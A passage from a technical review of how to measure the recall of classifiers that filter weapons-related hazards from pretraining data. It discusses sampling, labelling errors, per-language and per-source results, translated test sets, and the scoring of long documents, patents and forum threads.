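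Oversampling high-scoring items too heavily can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling items in proportion to their risk score made the interval around the estimate 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Sampling by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times wider than proportional sampling did, because a few items received very large weights. When the researchers made the risk scores much less informative, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed correct on average.

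### Checking the labels

If a large model labels the items, its false alarms can ruin the estimate. Dobi and colleagues write the measured share of violations as rθ + f(1 − θ), where θ is the true share, r is the labeller's recall and f is the share of harmless items it wrongly marks as violations. When θ is tiny, most of the measured share comes from the second term, which represents false alarms.

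Suppose a slice of a million documents contains 500 hazards, and a filter removes 450 of them along with about 10,000 harmless documents. The other 50 hazards are among the roughly 990,000 documents it keeps. If the teacher wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless documents as hazardous, about 990 of the harmless documents the filter kept will be counted as missed hazards. Measured recall would then be about 30% instead of the true 90%.

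Dobi and colleagues give a formula that corrects for this, θ = (measured share − f) / (r − f), but it becomes unreliable when the false alarm rate is close to the measured share, as it would be here. It is better to have experts read every document that the teacher marked below the threshold, which takes little work because a sample contains few of them. The patent example had four real ones, and false alarms would add perhaps five more.

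Hazards that the teacher fails to recognise are harder to deal with. If it overlooks the same share of hazardous documents above and below the threshold, the errors cancel and the recall estimate stays right. But the student was trained on the teacher's labels, so it probably overlooks many of the same documents. These aren't counted as misses, which makes the recall estimate too high. Experts therefore also need to read a random sample of documents the teacher labelled harmless, without seeing the teacher's labels. For documents in Polish or Chinese, they need to know the language as well as the science.

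### A separate result for each slice

On the invented corpus in the first section, the filter had an overall recall of 88.8% but caught only 40% of the non-English hazards. A pooled test set also contains too few documents from small slices for developers to detect such a problem with any confidence. If 8% of 200 test hazards are non-English, that is only 16 documents, and if the filter catches 6 of them, the confidence interval for recall runs from 18% to 61%. Each slice therefore needs enough test hazards to make the interval as narrow as the developer wants.

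The developer should choose the slices before looking at the results, because it is easy to merge a weak slice into a strong one afterwards. With 20 slices, about one of the 95% confidence intervals will miss the true recall by chance, so the developer should take a second sample from any unexpectedly bad slice before retraining the filter.

Guard models with similar English scores can perform very differently in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check whether a chatbot's replies follow a written policy. On English dialogues, the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss-safeguard had F1 scores of 97 and 95. When both the dialogues and the policies were in African languages, their scores fell to 78 and 52. These lower scores are averages over ten languages, so they may hide further differences.

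Separate scores also matter when a developer compares two versions of a classifier. Rathi and Radford tested a version of their medical classifier that labels individual tokens instead of whole documents, using one test set that mixed papers with web pages and another with only web pages. When they added more PubMed papers to the encoder's pretraining, F1 rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on the mixed set and fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on the web pages. The differences are small enough to be noise, but anyone looking only at the mixed score would have seen an improvement.

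### Translated and native test documents

Sampling from the corpus yields native text, meaning text that people wrote in the language being tested. But hazardous texts in a small language may be so rare that a developer prefers to translate English ones. Translation is common in safety testing. Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* and found that only 8 consisted entirely of native text. Most of the others mixed native, translated and synthetic material. JQL, a set of multilingual quality filters, was also tested on a translated test set.

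One advantage of translating a document is that the English and Polish versions have the same content, so a difference in score must come from the language or the translation. But translated text differs from native text. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that simple classifiers can tell the two apart and that translated test sets tend to be easier, which inflates scores.

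How well a translated test can replace a native one seems to depend on what the native test covers. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared translations of MMLU, a widely used English exam-style benchmark, with native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They ranked 29 language models on both tests in each pair and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical order. Agreement reached 0.89 for native tests that shared much of MMLU's school and university content, but was only 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events. After they accounted for model size and general ability in the language, the translated score clearly helped to predict the native score in four of seven comparisons. It did not help significantly for the Swedish questions, but that test was also the only one with open-ended answers, so the format may explain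 part of the result.

These tests evaluated language models rather than classifiers, but they suggest that translated papers could help a developer rank several students on Polish papers, since laboratory science is much the same in Polish and English. Translated papers are probably a less reliable guide to recall on Polish forum posts, where people use local abbreviations and product names. Even when the rankings agree, the scores may be wrong, because every student could do ten points worse on native text without changing the order.

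Translation also introduces errors. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 71% of a language model's plain translations of English safety prompts into Bengali and 36% of those into Malay. When a model also criticised and revised the translations, these rates fell to 12% and 3%.

Discarding bad translations creates a different problem, because the remaining documents may be the ones that are easy to classify. Abdullahi and colleagues used an automatic quality score to discard weak translations and kept only 98 of their 388 Igbo test items. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a stricter check for a multilingual safety dataset. Its developers translated each text back into English and kept it only if an existing guard model gave the original and the back-translation the same label. A test set made this way would lack many of the documents that a classifier is likely to mislabel.

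*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual guard model that was both trained and tested on text translated from English. The paper calls its benchmark a true out-of-distribution test because the English texts and translation methods differed from those used for the training data. The benchmark does test the guard on new topics and wording, but not on text that native speakers wrote. A low score on translated documents is a good reason to worry about recall in that language, but a high score still has to be confirmed on documents written by native speakers.

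### Anthropic's test on synthetic documents

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The model wrote harmless examples by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version without refusal training wrote harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP.

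Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content, was the best classifier on these documents, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have been too expensive, so the team used the small model for the full scan and tried adding Sonnet as a second step.

The team then trained language models on filtered and unfiltered versions of real data and measured how well each model answered WMDP questions. The small classifier worked better alone than with the second step. The two-step filter slightly increased WMDP performance instead of reducing it. If the team had relied on the F1 scores, they would probably have chosen the two-step filter.

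Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones, which would be distribution shift. This is plausible, since a short, direct answer to an exam question looks little like a patent or a long forum thread. They also suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, but that a fine-tuned model can learn to recognize it from examples.

Other explanations also fit the results. Sonnet was judging text that Sonnet had written, and the harmful and harmless examples came from different versions of it, so differences in style could have revealed which were harmful. Combining two steps may also have reduced recall. If the second step only confirms or rejects what the first one flagged, then at the same threshold it can lower recall but not raise it, however good it is on its own.

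The classifiers may also have targeted something different from what the final test measured. Sonnet's prompt defined harmful content, but a language model could learn WMDP answers from background science that looks harmless. Rathi and Radford point out that a document can strengthen an unwanted ability without containing the knowledge the classifier is meant to detect. If a second step restored such documents to the training data, it would weaken the filter even if every classification matched the written definition.

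Finally, the slight increase could be noise. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% on WMDP, where guessing would score 25%, and the margin of 0.4 points is about 5% of the model's advantage over guessing. The F1 gap of 0.02 is also small. On a test of 500 documents, for example, an accuracy of 95% has a Wilson interval of about 92.7% to 96.6%.

The team read some of the real documents that the filter flagged and found them harmful. This supports the filter's precision but doesn't measure its recall. A useful follow-up would be to have experts label real documents on which the two classifiers disagreed, without seeing either classifier's label. If Sonnet was right about most of them, the fault would lie in how the steps were combined or how harm was defined, and distribution shift would be a less likely cause.

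### The Deep Ignorance blocklist and its 98% recall

O'Brien and colleagues tested their blocklist on two sets of documents. The first contained only papers from WMDP and related collections and rewrites of those papers. The blocklist flagged 98.02% of the 9,782 hazardous documents in this set, with a precision of 58.28%. The second set added web pages labelled by Llama, 1,027 of them hazardous and 6,637 harmless. On this larger set, recall was 98.21% and precision was 44.02%.

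At first sight, the blocklist seems to work as well on web pages as on papers. But, as the previous section mentioned, Llama labelled only pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist could not miss any of them. The new recall follows from the old one by arithmetic:

(0.9802 × 9,782 + 1,027) / 10,809 ≈ 98.2%.

The fall in precision also follows from how the team chose the pages. On the first set, the blocklist correctly flagged about 9,588 documents and wrongly flagged about 6,864. Adding the web pages raises the correct flags to 10,615 and the wrong ones by 6,637:

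10,615 / (10,615 + 6,864 + 6,637) ≈ 44.0%.

Both results match the reported figures, so testing the blocklist on these web pages gave no evidence about its recall on the web. O'Brien and colleagues take the results as a sign that the filter probably removes the vast majority of hazardous documents. That conclusion is fair for papers like those in WMDP, but the test doesn't show whether the filter catches web pages that explain the same techniques without the listed terms.

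Even for papers, the 98% was measured under rather favourable conditions. The hazardous test documents came from the same collection as the terms, and three quarters of them were rewrites, which mostly keep the papers' technical vocabulary. The large test set makes the statistical uncertainty small, but it doesn't measure recall on abstracts, forum posts or foreign-language pages.

A modest random sample of unflagged web pages would fill much of this gap. Llama classified about 11.4% of the flagged pages it was given as hazardous, which would mean about 3.9 million hazardous pages among all 34.5 million flagged ones. If 0.1% of the 375.4 million unflagged pages are hazardous by the same lenient standard, the blocklist's recall on web text is about 91%, and if 1% are, it is about 51%. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged pages would contain about three hazardous pages in the first case and thirty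 in the second. Biologists would have to read every page that Llama marked as hazardous, because a false alarm rate of only 0.1% would produce about three false alarms, as many as the real hazards in the first case.

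## Scoring scientific papers, patents and forum posts

A student classifier tends to remove too many harmless scientific papers because they share much of their vocabulary with hazardous ones. Patents are hard to score because they are long and use deliberately general legal terms, and forum posts are hard to score because they may make sense only next to the posts they answer. There is some direct evidence about hazard filters on papers, very little on forum posts and apparently none on patents, so much of what follows comes from other kinds of classifier.

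### Shared jargon and broken words in papers

Among papers on a single subject, the share a keyword filter removes depends mostly on the keywords chosen. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, ran three keyword lists over CORD-19, a large collection of papers on coronaviruses. A short list of very specific terms removed 0.46% of the records, a list of biosafety terms chosen by people removed 20.87%, and a combined list removed 70.40%. Meng and Zhang didn't label the papers, so their results don't show which list came closest to the true share of hazardous ones. The same terms also occur in both vaccine trials and experiments that make a virus more dangerous.

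A student classifier that reads whole passages should do better, but jargon shared by harmless and hazardous texts still causes errors. Most of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed from their final training stage were papers. The two examples they print are a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and a study of small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients. Both look like ordinary medical research. The team set the threshold at only 0.0105, which removed 4.96% of the documents in that stage. A version with a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02%, so more than half of the original removals had scores below 0.5. O'Brien and colleagues think their false alarm rate is probably high, but they didn't measure it on the real corpus because that would have taken too much labelling.

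Technical text also causes false alarms in broader safety classifiers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a classifier that rated training documents for harm from 0 to 5. An audit relabelled 975 documents that the classifier had rated as severe. It confirmed that rating for only 2.7% of them and found 61% to be benign, including source code and safety data sheets, which describe a chemical's dangers so that people can avoid them. The audit covered only documents with scores of 3 or more, so it does not measure recall.

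More detailed labels might help. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides biological content into three sets: the most dangerous information, biomedical research that others could misuse, and related biology. A teacher model that used these categories instead of yes or no would give the student explicit examples of harmless text on neighbouring subjects. *BioTIER* tests whether chatbots refuse risky prompts, so it doesn't show that a student can learn the same boundaries from documents.

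Rare terms are also difficult for encoders, which read text as word pieces from a fixed vocabulary and split any term that has no entry. "Hemadsorption", the sticking of red blood cells to virus-infected cells, is on O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist. An encoder might split it into "hem", "ads" and "orption", none of which has much to do with viruses. Unless that combination was common in the pretraining text, the encoder has to rely on the surrounding words for the meaning. Bad PDF extraction can cause the same problem with common words by putting spaces inside them, as in Hugging Face's example "A t t h e S how".

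Older encoders pretrained on scientific papers haven't worked as well as ModernBERT, a newer encoder. O'Brien and colleagues found that ModernBERT did better than SciBERT, which has a vocabulary built from papers, and attributed this to ModernBERT's ability to read 8,192 tokens at once. Rathi and Radford also got worse results from SciBERT and from BioLinkBERT, a biomedical encoder, than from ModernBERT-large. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the vocabulary, since the encoders also differ in age, size and training, but they do suggest that a scientific vocabulary isn't enough to make up for an older encoder.

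### The medical classifier experiments

Rathi and Radford compared encoders in more detail, using the version of their medical classifier that scores each token separately. To label individual tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable theme. They found 600 features with medical themes and marked a token as medical if at least two of these responded strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count as medical, not just "catheter".

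Each student was a linear head trained on a frozen encoder. The validation set had the same mix as the training data, about 75% academic papers, while the test set was entirely educational web pages.

| Encoder | Validation F1 (mostly papers) | Test F1 (all web pages) |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| New encoder of the same general type, 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
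| Pair of models reading in opposite directions, 61 million each | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same pair, with half its pretraining text from PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Larger version, 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Final version, 224 million | 0.856 | 0.894 |

Every student scored higher on the web pages than on the mixed set, but this is weak evidence that learning mostly from papers did no harm. About a quarter of the training documents were web pages from the same collection as the test set, so the web pages weren't a new source. F1 also depends on how common medical tokens are in each set. The table is therefore more useful for choosing an encoder than for judging how well a student performs on a new source. As the previous section noted, the small changes from adding PubMed text may be noise.

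Rathi and Radford chose bidirectional encoders, which use the words on both sides of a token to represent it. In "the virus had spread to every laptop in the office", a model that reads only from left to right represents "virus" before it reaches "laptop". A bidirectional encoder can use "laptop" to rule out the medical meaning. This matters less when a classifier gives one label to a whole document, because a left-to-right model has read everything by the last token.

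The table doesn't show how large this benefit is, since every encoder in it is bidirectional. The encoders in the first two rows learned by filling in hidden words. Rathi and Radford replaced this kind of encoder with a pair of models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, and joined their outputs. They expected this to help because training on hidden words can leave artefacts that make a fixed encoder harder to use. The pair also had nearly twice as many parameters as the encoder it replaced, which may explain part of the gain.

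The document classifier reached an F1 of 0.922 on the validation set and 0.941 on the test set. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because judging whether a document is medical is a different task from marking each medical token in it.

Token and document classifiers also differed in how well they learned from a weaker classifier's labels. Rathi and Radford trained heads on a 13-million-parameter encoder, using up to half of the training data, and had these weak classifiers label the other half. They then used those labels to train a head on the 224-million-parameter encoder. The strong token classifier did better than the weak one that labelled its data, but the strong document classifier did worse than its weak counterpart, as the first section mentioned. This may be because the token classifier had more labels, which gave individual mistakes more chance to cancel out.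 The full training set had 8.2 million labelled tokens from 128,000 documents, or about 64 per document. Rathi and Radford didn't test this explanation.

Separating medical text from everything else is also easier than separating dangerous virology from ordinary virology, which a hazard classifier has to do. *DETER* (2026), which describes a related training method and also uses medicine as a proxy, warns that its results may not extend to hazardous capabilities.

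### From web pages to PDFs

Many papers, patents and manuals reach a training corpus as PDFs. For FinePDFs, Hugging Face had a teacher model label about 300,000 PDFs for each of four prompts and trained new student classifiers on those labels. One prompt repeats the scoring rules from *The FineWeb Datasets* almost word for word, with "web page" changed to "PDF file". The developer of a hazard filter can do the same by keeping the written definition and collecting new labels from the new source. Hugging Face doesn't report how a web-trained classifier performs on labelled PDFs, which would directly test the effect of a change in source.

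Another prompt rewarded expert-level writing. Filtering with it was hardly better than not filtering, and stricter cut-offs made the language models worse. Hugging Face suggests that its benchmarks contained no graduate-level questions, so they may have been unable to show a benefit. A hazard filter has the same problem if its final test covers only knowledge found in papers.

Even a student trained on PDFs can miss many of the rare documents it is meant to find. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs-Edu classifier (hin_Deva)* gives results for the Hindi version, where the student matched the teacher's exact score on 75% of 13,933 held-out documents. But the teacher gave only 488 documents a score of 3 or more, and the student found 356 of those, a recall of 73%. Of the documents the student scored at 3 or more, 29% had a teacher score below 3. The student's developers also warn that it may favour academic-looking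 text.

The same score can also mean different things on different sources. Hugging Face recommends a cut-off of 1.35 for its PDF classifiers, which keeps about the top 10% of English PDFs. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) reports that FineWeb's classifier gives about 8% of general web pages a score of 3 or more. The PDF and web classifiers had different teachers and encoders as well as different text, so the source doesn't explain the whole gap. *IMU-1* (2026), a recipe for training small language models, accordingly keeps web pages above 2.75 and PDFs above 1.75 in its first stage.

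PDFs sometimes score higher than web text. *Where Does the Signal Live?* adapted FineWeb's rules to medical education and applied them to documents already selected as medical. Scores for web text were spread over the whole range, while those for PDFs were mostly 4 or 5. *GneissWeb* (2025) found different score distributions even among categories of web page, and its filters worked better when they took the category into account. A developer should therefore plot a hazard classifier's scores for each source before choosing a threshold.

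A second classifier trained on different text can reduce a student's dependence on familiar sources. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared two web quality classifiers and found that only 368 websites appeared in both of their top 1,000 lists. It combined classifiers to find more good documents. A hazard filter could likewise remove every document that either of two students flags, which would catch more hazardous text but also remove the harmless documents that either one flags by mistake.

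### Long documents

The median document in FinePDFs has about 5,300 characters, roughly twice as many as in the web corpora that Hugging Face compared it with. The gap is much larger for the longest 5% of documents, which exceed about 68,000 characters in FinePDFs but only 11,000 to 13,000 in the other corpora. A student model has to process such documents in chunks, and the developer has to combine the chunk scores into one decision.

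Suppose that a single flagged chunk removes a document, as in O'Brien and colleagues' filter. If each harmless chunk has a false alarm rate f, and the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly removing a harmless document with n chunks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 0.5%, this probability is 0.5% for one chunk, 4.9% for 10, 18% for 40 and 63% for 200. Forty chunks of 8,192 tokens are the length of a very long book. With an older encoder that reads only 512 tokens at a time, forty chunks are about 20,000 tokens, a length that a long patent can reach.

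Errors within a document usually aren't independent, because the chunks share a subject and a style. If the errors always occurred together, the error rate for a 40-chunk document would stay at 0.5%, so the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 18%. Running the filter on a few hundred long, harmless documents would give a rough estimate. These should include plenty of virology textbooks, because correlated errors will make the filter remove some subjects far more often than others.

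The next table compares three rules on a document of 40 chunks. It assumes independent errors, a 0.5% chance of flagging each harmless chunk and a 90% chance of flagging each hazardous one.

| Rule | Harmless document | Hazard in one chunk | Hazard spread over three chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the document if any chunk is flagged | 18% chance of removal | 92% chance of removal | 99.9% chance of removal |
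| Remove the document if two chunks are flagged | 1.7% chance of removal | 16% chance of removal | 98% chance of removal |
| Remove only the flagged chunks | loses 0.5% of its text on average | 90% chance of removing the hazard | 73% chance of removing all three chunks |

Removing a document only if two of its chunks are flagged nearly eliminates false removals, but it misses most hazards that fit into one chunk. That may be acceptable with 512-token chunks, because a full laboratory protocol would probably cover several of them. With 8,192-token chunks, the rule would let through most long documents that contain a single protocol.

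Averaging a document's chunk scores works badly. If one chunk scores 0.95 and the other 39 score 0.02, the mean is 0.04, so a harmless microbiology textbook that scores 0.10 throughout would rank as more hazardous. A mean suits a quality filter, which judges the document as a whole, but a model can learn a technique from a single hazardous passage however much harmless text surrounds it.

Top-k averaging, which uses only the k highest scores, is a compromise. With k = 3, the document with the hazardous chunk scores 0.33. A harmless document with one stray score of 0.80 and the rest at 0.02 scores 0.28, so a threshold of 0.30 would separate the two. This works only if false alarms tend to score lower than real hazards, which is least likely on an unfamiliar source.

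To save computation, Hugging Face scored only the first and last 2,048 tokens of long PDFs in FinePDFs and took the higher score. The dataset card lists a ceramic hob manual that scored 1.42 at the beginning and 0.67 at the end. The classifier processed less than half of the manual's text. This shortcut is reasonable for educational value, since the opening of a textbook is a fair guide to the rest. On a scientific paper, it would cover mostly the abstract, introduction and references and could skip the methods section entirely, so a hazard filter has to score every chunk.

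Removing passages instead of whole documents avoids most of the tradeoff between catching hazardous text and losing harmless text. Rathi and Radford went as far as filtering single tokens. They replaced each medical token with a placeholder and didn't train the language model to predict it. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents weakened the model much less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. In smaller models, filtering tokens also damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge.

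A developer may not need labels for individual passages to do this. Rathi and Radford also had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or sentences, then gave every token the label of the text that contained it. Token classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. The method may work less well for hazards, because an article about medicine is medical nearly throughout, but a 300-page manual may have only one hazardous page. Labeling the whole manual hazardous would mislabel the other 299.

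For long documents, it is sensible to have a larger model check each flagged chunk together with its neighbours. If the model confirms the hazard, the developer removes the passage, or the whole document if several passages are hazardous. With one neighbour on each side, the larger model would read only about 1.5% of the harmless chunks, even though as many as 18% of harmless 40-chunk documents would contain a flagged chunk. Anthropic's two-step filter, described in the previous section, did no better than its first step alone, so the developer should measure how many hazardous passages the second check wrongly returns to the training data.

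### Patents

Patents are very long and use wording that is rare on web pages. A patent's claims define what its owner can stop others from doing, so lawyers word them as broadly as they can. A patent on bread may call flour "a cereal-derived substrate" and an oven "a heating means", and one claim may cover any yeast from a list of twenty species. If a student classifier were trained on recipes, few of these words would have been in its training data. Many patents also contain worked examples with quantities and temperatures. These read more like the methods section of a paper, but they may fill only a few pages.

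Broad drafting can also cause false alarms. A patent on a disinfectant may name dozens of viruses and bacteria that the product kills but explain nothing about them. A student model that relies on vocabulary scores such a list like virology text. If one chunk is enough to remove a document, the filter could remove the entire patent because of that list.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested them on a hazard filter. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Rathi and Radford had a separate source of patents. FinePDFs includes patents, and its dataset card shows one for the design of a screen display, with an educational score of 0.55. The software couldn't identify a language on six of the patent's eight pages, which are presumably drawings. A low score is correct for a document that teaches so little, but this easy case doesn't show how well a classifier would score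 patents on laboratory methods.

A first test would be fairly simple to set up because patent offices give every patent detailed subject codes, so a developer could sample heavily from microbiology and chemistry instead of searching all patents. Experts would label the claims, the general description and the worked examples separately. If the student found hazardous examples but missed hazardous claims, the legal wording would be the likely cause. If it did well on every part but wrongly removed many whole patents, the developer should change the rule for combining chunks before collecting more training labels.

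### Forum posts

Forum posts are often too short for the student classifier to identify their subject. A post on a baking forum might read "75 was soup, went back to 68 and left it in the fridge overnight, way better". A baker will recognise the numbers as percentages of water in a dough and the night in the fridge as a slow, cold rise, but the post mentions neither bread nor dough. The question it answers may be ten posts further up, and the temperature and baking time may come from two other people. The thread therefore teaches the method even though each post looks harmless on its own.

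The student should therefore score threads rather than single posts. The developer can join the title, the opening question and as many consecutive replies as fit into a chunk, repeating the title and question at the start of each new chunk. Very long threads then have the same problem as long PDFs. The training labels should come from threads in the same format, because a student trained on complete articles has had no fragments to learn from. Slang is harder, because a model that hasn't learned hobbyists' nicknames can't label real posts correctly or rewrite papers as realistic posts.

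The only direct evidence comes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. O'Brien and colleagues found that the student kept many of the StackExchange documents that their blocklist would have removed, while the two mostly agreed on papers and web pages. Most of the StackExchange documents the student removed looked like false alarms. One explained "doublets", an error in genetic sequencing where two cells are read as one. This shows that a student can improve greatly on a keyword list and still be imprecise, but not how many hazardous threads it missed. StackExchange is also an easier case than most forums because its posts use full sentences and its questions are edited.

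Classifiers for other kinds of harm have produced very different results when moved between platforms. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) used naive Bayes, a simple method based on word counts, and measured AUC, the chance that a random violent post scores higher than a random non-violent one (0.5 for guessing). Cross-validation within a single dataset gave an AUC of 0.807. A model trained on the InViS dataset scored 0.795 on YouTube posts, and one trained on YouTube scored 0.736 on InViS. These drops are modest, but the non-violent posts were chosen at random, so most of them probably had nothing to do with violence, and telling a hazardous chemistry thread from a harmless one is harder than that.

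*Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) reports a much larger drop. On 2,883 Twitter posts, four classifiers had AUCs of 0.596 to 0.611, about 38% to 40% below their original scores, which must have been close to 0.99. On Reddit, the three classifiers that hadn't trained on the test collection lost more than 30%. But both test sets came from research on emotions, and a post labelled as sad doesn't necessarily show a mental health problem. Part of the drop may therefore come from a change in what the labels mean, the concept shift described in the first section.

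Anyone comparing a hazard filter's recall on articles and forum threads should have the same experts label both, using one written definition. Otherwise, lower recall on threads could reflect disagreement between labelers about what counts as hazardous, which adding forum examples to the training data wouldn't fix.

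## What English labels miss in other languages

An English-trained filter can miss a hazardous Polish page, so that the page never reaches the student. If the page does reach the student, which was trained on English labels, its score may fall below the threshold set for English or be little better than random. Most of the evidence comes from guard models and general-purpose classifiers.

### The path of one Polish page

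Suppose the bread-baking student from the first section, which learned only from English recipes, has to filter a corpus containing a Polish page on rye sourdough.

Builders of English corpora first try to remove text in other languages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that the pipeline for the open corpus Dolma 3 keeps a page only if a language classifier gives it more than a 65% probability of being English and it contains at least two very common English words. This rule should drop a page written entirely in Polish, including any hazardous text on it, but may keep hazardous instructions in Polish that are surrounded by English navigation menus and comments.

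In a multilingual corpus, language identification may instead decide which classifier or threshold a page gets, so a misidentified page can get the wrong one. English text can also be misidentified. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) read 200 lines that a language classifier had marked as non-English in a collection of stories. They found that 55 were English, many of them snippets of dialogue. Slang-filled forum posts could plausibly be mislabeled in the same way.

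The keyword blocklist comes next. An English blocklist flags few foreign-language pages, so most enter the training data without the student classifier checking them. This limits how much a better student can improve recall. If the blocklist sends 20% of the hazardous Polish pages to the student and the student catches 40% of those, overall recall is 8%, and a perfect student would raise it only to 20%.

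An English tokenizer tends to break ordinary Polish words into meaningless pieces, as it does with rare scientific terms in English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer report that Basque text takes 2.59 tokens per word with the tokenizer of RoBERTa, an English encoder, and 1.78 with that of XLM-R, a multilingual one. A chunk of 8,192 tokens would therefore hold about 3,200 Basque words with RoBERTa's tokenizer and 4,600 with XLM-R's. Some older tokenizers do worse and replace many words in non-Latin scripts with a placeholder, which removes their meaning before the text reaches the encoder. A developer can count tokens per word and placeholders in each language without labeled data.

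The encoder also needs to have learned the language, and some languages have far less text to learn from than others. mC4, a web corpus in 101 languages, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested how well encoders label parts of speech in more than 50 languages. RoBERTa's accuracy depended more on how much of a language its pretraining text happened to contain than on how similar the language's grammar was to English.

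RoBERTa trailed XLM-R by 12.5 points on average when the researchers trained only a head, but by 2.65 points when they trained the whole encoder. Training the whole encoder can evidently make up for much of the missing pretraining. However, this experiment used labels in each language, so it doesn't show how well a student trained only on English labels would do.

### Low scores and useless scores

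A page that gets through all this must still score above a threshold that the developer probably chose using English text. The hypothetical student classifier below fails in a different way in each of two languages.

| Language | Recall at the English threshold | Threshold needed for 90% recall | Harmless documents removed at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0.50 | 1% |
| Polish | 35% | 0.12 | 2% |
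| Javanese | 5% | 0.01 | 88% |

In Polish, the student ranks hazardous documents above harmless ones but gives them all low scores, so lowering the threshold fixes nearly all of the problem. In Javanese, it can hardly tell the two apart, and catching 90% of the hazardous documents means removing most of the Javanese text. To tell which problem a student has, the developer can score a few dozen hazardous documents in the language and a few hundred harmless ones on neighbouring subjects, then calculate the AUC. The developer needs a new threshold if the AUC is near 1 and a different student if it is near 0.5.

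Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, used harmless text to test how a single confidence threshold affects different languages. They gave three commercial classifiers 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages, and accepted an answer only if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.9. One classifier correctly recognised a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English answer was accepted. Among requests that a classifier got right in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average.

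Setting a separate threshold for each language didn't close the gap. When Yao and colleagues set each threshold to allow 5% errors among accepted answers, the classifiers' acceptance rate was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher for English requests than the average for other languages. The gap therefore came partly from the classifiers' accuracy and ranking.

A standard calibration check may not reveal these differences between languages. It compares a classifier's probabilities with how often its answers are right, so a classifier can pass in two languages even if its confidence is much lower in one of them. For one of the three classifiers, the check's result in every other language was within 1.8 points of the English result, but the share of accepted requests was up to 32 points lower than in English. Developers should therefore measure recall at the threshold they actually use.

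The gap was even larger, at 25 to 33 points, on requests that native speakers of 16 African languages wrote and other people translated into English, so poor translations don't explain it either. Translating the 51-language requests into English before classifying them reduced the gap at the 0.9 threshold to about 1 point. Translating a whole corpus would take a lot of computation, but translating a small slice with many suspected hazards might be practical.

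Vangala and Vangala (2026) demonstrate the second problem in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*. They trained a simple classifier to label tweets in 12 languages as positive, negative or neutral, then tested it on Oromo and Tigrinya, which it had never seen. With a threshold shared by all languages, it labelled 9% of the Oromo tweets and 17% of the Tigrinya tweets without human help. Only 34% and 38% of those labels were right, about the same as guessing. Thresholds fitted to the two languages sent at least 95% of the tweets to a person. People can't review millions of documents for a hazard filter, so its developer would have to remove nearly everything in the language or let nearly everything in.

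A classifier for news topics did much better on Somali, which was in its training data. A separate threshold raised the accuracy of its automatic labels from 79.5% to 94.4%, but also raised the share of articles sent to a person from 9.5% to 42.9%.

### Results for harm classifiers

Nobody seems to have published a hazard filter's recall separately for each language. O'Brien and colleagues trained their student on English and noticed that it wrongly removed French exercises, probably as a result. These are false alarms, so they don't show how much hazardous text the filter misses in other languages.

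The closest published example is the toxicity filter described in *Apertus* (2025), a report on a multilingual language model. The filter uses XLM-R with a separate classifier head for each of nine languages. The model's developers used it to remove the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each of these languages from the training corpus. This avoids the problem of low scores, because only the ranking within a language matters. But removing a fixed share works badly for a rare hazard. If 0.05% of documents are hazardous, even a perfect ranking would remove 99 harmless documents for each hazardous one. The filter also didn't cover nearly all of the corpus's 1,811 languages.

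Guard models have had far more testing. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model on 17 languages and compared it with existing guard models. The F1 scores below are for RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts, and MultiJail, a collection of harmful requests. Each "other" column covers several languages.

| Guard model | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, other | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other |
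|---|---|---|---|---|
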